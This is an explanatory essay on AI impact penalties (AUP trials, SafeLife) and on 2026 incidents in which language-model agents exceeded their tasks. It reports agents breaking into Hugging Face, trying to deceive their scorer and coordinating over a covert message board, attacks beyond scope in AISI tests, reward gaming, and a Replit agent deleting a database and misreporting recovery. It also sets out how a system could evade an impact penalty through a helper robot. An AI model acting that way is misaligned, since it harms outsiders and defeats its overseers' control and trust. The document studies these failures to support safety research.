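The future-task trials added a puzzle in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The coins vanish when the agent collects them, so the task is irreversible. With two coins and two boxes, Krakovna and colleagues recorded two side effects per episode for an agent with no bonus. An agent with a bonus for being able to return to the start did no better. Future-task agents caused none when they calculated the bonus exactly, and about one every two episodes when a neural network estimated it. With a third coin and a third box, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but using the neural network reduced side effects from three per episode to about one.

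Turner's group ran AUP on five boards. In each, the agent could do its task but should not have a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person who is pacing up and down
- disabling its own off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

Each agent had 20 moves per episode and, by default, 30 random auxiliary goals and a weight of 0.67. The researchers then removed one part of the design at a time to see which tests the agent would fail.

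| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability | Off switch, vase |
| AUP that counts only losses | Off switch |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Vase |
| AUP without a model of the world | Off switch |
| Full AUP | None |

The version without a model fails because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose the operators will switch the agent off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives one point for each step the agent is on. With the discount factor used in the trials, 0.996, disabling the switch now makes 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 points attainable. Waiting one step leaves 249 attainable, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and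 being switched off is 250. Full AUP avoids this by simulating several idle steps after each action, so the comparison includes the shutdown.

The off-switch test also supports counting gains. The losses-only version of AUP failed it. In a related test in the 2018 paper, when the penalty was measured against a world in which the agent had never acted, the losses-only versions of AUP and relative reachability disabled the switch, while the versions that counted every difference left it alone.

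Random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough on the crate board. If abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of goals to find one that resembled "do not have side effects". The penalty's weight mattered more. When it was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent could no longer score on the auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, the same as for the lamp system when it removes the sun.

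These results are better evidence about the parts of the design than about AUP as a whole. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it counted gains and used the same baseline. They devised the off-switch test themselves, and only the agents with a perfect model of the board could pass it. A street corner also has too many states and possible side effects to list, while a board has dozens of states and one side effect to avoid.

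### Trials in a larger world

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley described a harder test they had built. It uses the Game of Life, mathematician John Conway's simulation in which each cell of a large grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread and change a whole pattern. Wainwright and Eckersley called the avoidance of side effects "a large and unsolved problem", and judged that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

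Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli took up that challenge in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agent could move, do nothing, or create or destroy cells next to it. It earned points for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The world also contained green patterns, which did not affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted.

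SafeLife has billions of states, so the group could no longer assign a random score to each one. Instead, the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress each resulting screen into a single number, and the only auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal, and 3.9 million steps learning the real task with the AUP penalty. The table compares this agent with one that the group trained without a penalty, using a standard method called PPO.

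| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The reduction is modest on the last task and large on the others. On two tasks, the penalty did not slow the agent down. The group suspects that the penalty may have helped the agent learn, which would be strange for a goal unrelated to the task.

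The experiments compared AUP with a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. On two of the three tasks where only the agent changed the world, the cruder penalty led to fewer side effects than AUP but also less reward. Where new cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage is therefore clearest in a world that changes by itself, as a street does.

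The figures depend a good deal on the worlds used. When the group repeated the easiest building task with different settings, the default version of AUP earned 98 per cent of PPO's reward with just over half its side effects, whereas in the main trial it had caused only 28 per cent of PPO's side effects. The group tested the agents in the same eight worlds in which they had trained. Side effects tended to rise when the agents had more worlds to learn, though every version of AUP tried with these settings still caused fewer than PPO did. A high enough weight on the penalty made the agent stop moving.

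On the small boards, more auxiliary goals meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife an agent with one auxiliary goal did well and agents with four or eight did poorly. The group suspects that wrecking a pattern lowers what the agent could achieve on almost any goal, so one goal may be enough to detect the damage. That doesn't explain why agents with more goals did worse, and the reason remains unknown.

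In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner presents AUP as a way to limit an agent's impact while nobody knows how to align a very intelligent one with human interests. The trials can't show whether AUP would limit a very intelligent agent's impact, because the SafeLife agent learned by trial and error to avoid moves that lowered its reward. It had no information about how the penalty was calculated, and it could not build another machine. Turner and colleagues warn that developers "should not blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty."

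### A helper that the penalty does not count

AUP measures what the system *itself* could achieve. A capable system could therefore leave its own abilities unchanged and build another agent, a *subagent*, that holds the power instead. Stuart Armstrong developed this objection in a series of posts in February 2020. In an appendix to one of them, he notes that a powerful subagent has many ways to keep the original system's expected rewards fixed, which keeps the penalty very low.

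Suppose the lamp system builds a robot. A robot that obeyed the system would raise the penalty, because the system could order it to seize the grid and heat greenhouses, and so could tend more flower beds. The system therefore gives the robot a fixed program. If the system ever starts to tend flower beds or run fountains, the robot will help or hinder it just enough to keep the totals at ten. Otherwise the robot will keep the corner lit by any means.

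The lamp system's attainable scores are still 10 and 10, so building the robot adds little or nothing to the penalty. From then on the lamp system does nothing. Because AUP compares each action with doing nothing, the lamp system's penalty is exactly zero at every later step. The robot seizes the grid, and the promise about flower beds never takes effect because the lamp system never tends one.

The system may not even need a robot. It could rewire itself so that it can use the grid only for the lamp, and then seize the grid. The table's figures of 40 beds and 40 fountains apply only if the system can use the city's electricity for other purposes. If it can't, both figures stay at 10 and the penalty of 3 disappears, but the city still loses its power supply. Armstrong regards the underlying fault as the system's ability to restrict its own future actions, which lets it lower its measured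 abilities without giving up the power it wants to use.

Changing the baseline only partly helps. If the baseline is a world where the system never acted, doing nothing no longer guarantees a penalty of zero, and the robot has to keep what the lamp system can achieve at the baseline level for as long as both exist. Armstrong concluded that this would restrict the robot but leave it most of its power. In his analysis, relative reachability worked better with this baseline. That measure requires that the system can still reach the states it could reach before, so the robot can't make them unreachable. But relative reachability already allows gains in power.

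Another remedy would be to add the helper's abilities to the system's own. The formula would then need a definition of a helper, which may be no easier to write than a definition of a side effect. A robot that makes decisions clearly counts as a helper, but a clockwork timer that trips the city's circuit breakers has no goals or decisions to measure. If the formula instead counted everyone's abilities, the system would have a reason to stop the city's gardeners from getting better at growing flowers.

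Turner replied within days, proposing the system's own task as the auxiliary goal instead. He argued that a system gains power in order to do its task better. If the penalty applies to any increase in how well the system *could* do its task, a helper that limits this ability also holds back the task, so the system has no reason to build one. However, a lamp system penalised only for getting better at lighting corners could trample every flower bed in the city without penalty. One critic objected that the change gives up the protection against side effects that people wanted from AUP.

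Armstrong described a way round this version too, which another critic had pointed out first. The system can build its robot so that, at every stage, the expected result is the same whether it continues or pauses for a step. If it continues, the finished robot first makes both itself and the system lose a turn. If it pauses, the robot is ready a turn later but wastes no time. No stage therefore adds to the penalty, and once the robot is finished the system can sit idle as before.

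Turner largely accepted the point about self-imposed restrictions, but he doubted that it was fatal to AUP, because critics had said the same of earlier problems and most had turned out to be repairable. That is a reasonable expectation about a research programme, but it does not help anyone deciding whether to rely on the present formula. In AUP's favour, Armstrong's helpers have to satisfy many conditions at once, particularly when there are many auxiliary goals, so the objection applies only to a system capable enough to meet them. However, that is also the kind of system for which people most want a penalty.

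### Which other goals?

The results also depend on the auxiliary goals, even if the system builds nothing. In the table, removing the sun has a penalty of 1 because flowers and fountains need warmth. Suppose the goals were instead to calculate digits of pi and to store copies of old films. The lamp would still have electricity without the sun, so the system could do both as well as before. The penalty would then be zero, and the system would remove the sun however heavily the penalty was weighted.

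Adding more goals makes such gaps less likely but reduces the penalty for each harm. Suppose there are 1,000 goals, each with an attainable value of 10, and one of them concerns a particular resident's garden. If the system destroys the garden and nothing else changes, the scaled penalty is 10 / 10,000 = 0.001. With λ = 1, the system would destroy the garden to gain anything more than a thousandth of the hours in five years, or about 44 hours of correct lighting.

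Random goals have a related weakness, which came up in online discussions of AUP. Tipping out a bucket of water is trivial unless the water matters to somebody, and a formula that contains no information about people cannot distinguish the two cases. One critic argued more generally that no impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the system do useful work. Others replied, much as Naiff and Goel do, that a measure can include some human values without a full account of them. Turner and colleagues, for example, describe a robot that first learns to handle vases, clean floors and use the factory's equipment, and then takes on a more ambitious task with those earlier jobs as its auxiliary goals. It would be penalised for anything that affects vases, floors or equipment, without anyone having to list the individual harms.

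### AUP as one safeguard among several

More recent work builds AUP into larger designs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the weight as the system runs and replaces the attainable scores in the AUP penalty with scoring functions of any kind.

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi gives AUP a fixed place in a ranking. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, tries to make a system *corrigible*, which means that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The system has five separate objectives, in this order of priority:

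1. deferring to people
2. keeping its off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. having little impact, measured by a version of AUP
5. doing its task.

The final score is a weighted sum, but the weights are far enough apart that a better result on the task can't make up for a violation higher in the list. Nayebi keeps the objectives separate because no single reward summed over time can guarantee corrigibility in every setting where the system could tamper with its reward and catastrophes score well.

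The original AUP trials assumed that the agent could observe everything relevant. Nayebi's version works with beliefs. The system estimates how likely each possible state of the world is after its action, and how likely each would be if it had done nothing. The penalty is

penalty = average over auxiliary goals of |expected score after doing nothing − expected score after the action|

Two of the suggested auxiliary goals concern control over the system. One measures whether someone could still switch it off within a set number of steps, and the other measures whether its five objectives and their weights are unchanged.

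The central proof concerns a one-round game in which the system can act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a person's permission, or shut itself down. Nayebi proves that the best policy under these objectives is to wait whenever possible, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and keep the impact penalty at its minimum, and only then to do the task as well as it can. If the system makes errors in learning the objectives or in planning, the chance of a failure grows at most in proportion to those errors. A further theorem covers games with many rounds and systems that create other systems. It requires the created systems to obey shutdown commands too, and so addresses helpers directly, which the AUP formula alone does not.

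Ranking impact strictly above the task makes the choice of auxiliary goals matter even more. With the goals about flower beds and fountains, the lamp would stay dark, because lighting it has a penalty of 0.005 and no amount of light could outweigh that. With Nayebi's two goals about control, neither lighting the lamp nor the shade has a penalty, but preventing removal does, because it makes the system harder to switch off. Removing the sun affects neither goal at first, since the switch still works and the system's objectives are the same. If those were the only auxiliary goals, the rule at the top of the list would protect the sun, because it makes the system wait for a person who can refuse.

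## Disproportionate acts by language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools such as a command line or a web browser and let it work through a task in many steps, without a person approving each one. Companies now sell such agents widely, often for writing software. Because these agents can reach other people's computers, researchers can check whether small tasks lead real systems to take drastic steps.

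OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a case much like the lamp's, which the company found in its own training records. An agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a test social media site, but the site gave it no way to set one. The agent explored the computer, took full control of it and then changed the time. It earned a reward for this, and like the lamp's score, the reward depended on the result and not on what the agent had seized to get it.

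Agents have also acted drastically in everyday work. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test and live databases separate. The deletion did not help complete the task, so it fails on suitability, like the falconers' shooting examination. It shows that an agent can do disproportionate harm by mistake. The timestamp case is closer to the thought experiment because the drastic step in that case worked.

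### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. It gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

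Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared service for installing software, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, at most a few per cent of all the agents. But of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent took part.

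The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and copied four private code repositories. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems six days later. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

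Many of the agents had a task they could not complete. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat by calculating the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and they hoped that Hugging Face held useful information. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning how to deceive the scorer, more than stealing answers, seems to have been the main motive. They had an AI system label the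 motives that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
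| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag they had calculated. The attack was therefore unnecessary even for cheating, and it produced nothing that helped them trick the scorer. Soares's broom similarly keeps fetching water because it can't be certain that the cauldron is full, but its doubt is very small, while many of the agents expected their flags to be rejected.

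In the records that Wijk and colleagues read, agents often recognised the attack as out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted the same problem but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In July, before those records were read, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

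Carreira's remark may still be right, because an agent can knowingly trespass yet avoid needless damage. One agent kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete any of Hugging Face's machines. Another asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and a third vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person. In the examples Wijk and colleagues give, only one agent refused to join the attack. In about 1,300 records, they found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one.

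These findings about motives need some caution. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more text than people could read, so they did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors, some of which they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not closely inspect the labels behind the table. The reasoning a model writes down also may not be what caused its action.

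### Attacks nobody asked for in other tests

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent practises hacking, using 122 runs across seven models. The agents had to break into three simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's account, the task prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI had connected the agents to the live internet so that they could download tools.

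Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. AISI identified 19 such actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. In one run, an agent tried to slip a harmful change into somebody else's software project, while a second agent pretended to have reviewed it. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI was not aware of any real-world harm.

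The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that detect hacking. Those conditions explain how the agents were able to attack outsiders better than they explain why the agents did so when they had a simulated network to attack.

AISI later studied the same kind of behaviour in full simulation, where no outsider could be harmed. It looked for *supply-chain attacks*, which reach a target by tampering with software that the target relies on. In results published on 28 September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, carried out such unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

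OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), by contrast, presents Astra as less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports figures from Astra's system card, OpenAI's published document on the model's risks. In a comparison covering 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73.

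Both results could be correct. The tests differ in how much temptation they offer, and an agent needs skill as well as inclination to complete an attack. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for hacking, which means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model that attempts fewer attacks may still complete more of them if it fails less often. In that case, a developer could make a model better behaved on average while the damage from its rare lapses grew.

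AISI's study of cheating in its cyber evaluations, also from July, is the nearest thing to a benchmark of excessive action. The study counted an agent as cheating if it took an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model attempted this at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. The figure does not show how often the cheating was extreme, because the definition does not consider severity: looking up a forbidden answer counts the same as breaking into a company.

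### How common such acts are

METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by the big developers' agents, such as escaping from a test, faking a result or going against what a user wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a rate from that count without knowing the number of runs in which an incident could have happened. Forty-four cases in a thousand runs would be alarming evidence about ordinary use, while the same number in a billion would mostly show that rare events happen in a large industry. The count also excludes incidents that nobody noticed.

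After four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic scanned a large set of records for signs of internet access and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of one in 2.3 million reviewed records. This rate cannot be compared with that of AISI's agents, which attacked outsiders in one run out of 12, because most of Anthropic's records probably offered the model neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone. A city choosing a controller for its lamp would need the rate for similar work with the safeguards it would actually use, and no published figure comes close to that.

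### Narrow goals and other explanations

These events fit parts of the argument that a small goal, like the one in the street-lamp thought experiment, can lead to a large act. The agents had a narrow objective, such as a flag or a timestamp. They met an obstacle, their score did not count harm to others, and they were able to find a drastic way around it. The premise that the agents were maximising is harder to support, because nobody knows whether these models rank plans by expected score. In the BioBlue experiments, small models lost track of a target range in ways that looked more like copying a pattern than maximising.

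Some of the agents' behaviour at OpenAI does not fit a maximiser with a narrow goal. Several reduced their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Other agents urged one to end its run early for an experiment, and it agreed despite having a very large budget left, reasoning that its own chances were perhaps already close to zero. A lamp scored only on its own corner would have no reason to help light another, even if it had nothing to lose. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which its models learned to share work through an official tool.

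According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents also joined the attack with no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, hoping to find something interesting. The lamp system in the thought experiment removes the sun because it calculates a gain of 39 hours. A habit of searching everywhere when stuck on a task would lead an agent to a drastic act without any such calculation.

OpenAI's training could have produced this habit. The company's investigation found many cases in which models were rewarded for gaming a task during training. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software by testing a hidden original, found a way to read the original and copied it exactly, and training reinforced the trick. Both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during training that contributed to the research model. The agents' persistence made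 this worse, because they rarely gave up on a task, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board.

This explanation is more compatible with the thought experiment than it first seems, because the training process, like the lamp's objective, rewarded results and gave no weight to the means. The lamp uses its faulty score to make every choice, whereas a trained model has learned habits from its faulty score, and these can appear even where they bring no reward. The remedy may therefore differ, because correcting the instructions for one task would leave the habits in place.

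Poor instructions explain less of the Hugging Face attack, because the agents had a clear rule and discussed it at length. AISI's prompt was less clear. It identified the networks to attack and excluded some systems by name, but a very literal reader might say it didn't mention the rest of the internet. A human tester probably wouldn't take that omission as permission to attack strangers, but a system that didn't know what its employer would object to might.

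Instructions do matter, however. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. In early experiments, this tendency could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. A system that only pursued a fixed score would not change so much because of a few paragraphs that didn't affect its scoring. OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

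Faulty tests played a part in most of the incidents. OpenAI had unintentionally set impossible tasks. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected it to the real internet. Attacking a simulated company harms nobody, so an act can be reasonable given the information a system has and still have disproportionate effects. This does not excuse the OpenAI agents that had recognised Hugging Face's systems as real and out of bounds. AISI seems to regard its own incident as more than a faulty test, since its further study in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 attacked.

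On this evidence, the commenter is right that narrow goals don't imply limited influence in real agents, since a task about one flag led to an intrusion at another company. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that a system will go to any length to gain the last fraction of a per cent. Most of these agents were stuck on a task and far from a perfect score, more like a lamp that can't light its corner at all than one already at 0.999.

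### Rules in words

Developers also try to make models act proportionately by writing down what they expect and training models to follow it. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, has a section on the *scope of autonomy*. Under it, before an agent works alone, the agent and the user should share an understanding of which intermediate goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Every scope also needs an end, after which the agent stops unless a person renews it. The engineer in the lamp thread wanted a five-year limit for much the same reason.

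Under a companion section on side effects, the model should give great weight to avoiding unintended ones, including those that come from acquiring money or computing power for the task. It should ask if it is unsure whether the user would accept a side effect, or if several methods would work about equally well but have different side effects. It should also make its effects easier to reverse, for example by backing up files before deleting them.

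Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Claude should not take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. It should be especially careful before a destructive step, because waiting for a person is usually most worthwhile then. Two passages apply to what later went wrong at OpenAI. If Claude can't see a way to do a task as specified, it may simply report this, which is much better than bypassing a safeguard. If other agents, including copies of itself, drift towards something harmful, it should not go along with them.

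Under the constitution, Claude should also strongly prefer conventional, expected behaviour. This preference is somewhat like a quantilizer, but a quantilizer's designer can calculate an upper limit on the probability of a bad plan. "Conventional" isn't defined numerically, so Claude has to decide what it means in each case.

An impact penalty weighs every effect against the task at a fixed rate. The written rules in both documents set no such rate, and unlike the penalty, they give the model the option of asking. If a language model ran the street lamp, lighting it at night would be within its scope. The shade would have side effects that the city might not accept, so the model should ask first. Seizing the grid would be outside its scope even if it improved the lighting.

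The rules can also draw on what a language model has learned about people. A model that can read the *Model Spec* already knows a good deal about what people mind, so its designers don't have to find a unit for comparing moths with wheat, or explain that breaking into a control room matters more than the electricity the intrusion uses. But a model can know that people would object to an action and still take it. In a maximiser with a penalty, the penalty enters every comparison because it is part of the score, whereas a written rule affects an action only as far as training has made the model follow it. Rewarding the model for results may at the same time be training it to ignore the rule.

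The agents that attacked Hugging Face could state the limits of their task, but according to Wijk and colleagues, their ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. Outsiders can't tell how much training in the *Model Spec* the research model had received, because OpenAI removed some details of its training from the published investigation. The AISI incident is a clearer failure for the constitution, since an Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI had switched off the filters around the models, but that doesn't remove what a model has learned about staying within its task.

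The system card's figures suggest that Astra's compliance improved in the tasks OpenAI examined, but AISI's simulations show that it still carries out unsanctioned attacks under other conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has warned since 9 September that not observing failures does not prove that the model is reliable in every setting. One reason is that models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

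OpenAI therefore does not rely only on the model's judgement. In its coding product, a second model can review any action that needs special permissions, and either block it or ask the user. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This resembles Arbital's suggestion of using an impact measure to decide when a plan needs operators' approval, except that a language model replaces the measure. The reviewer needs no formula for impact, but it has to recognise a harmful step from the action under review, and an intrusion can consist of many steps that each look routine.
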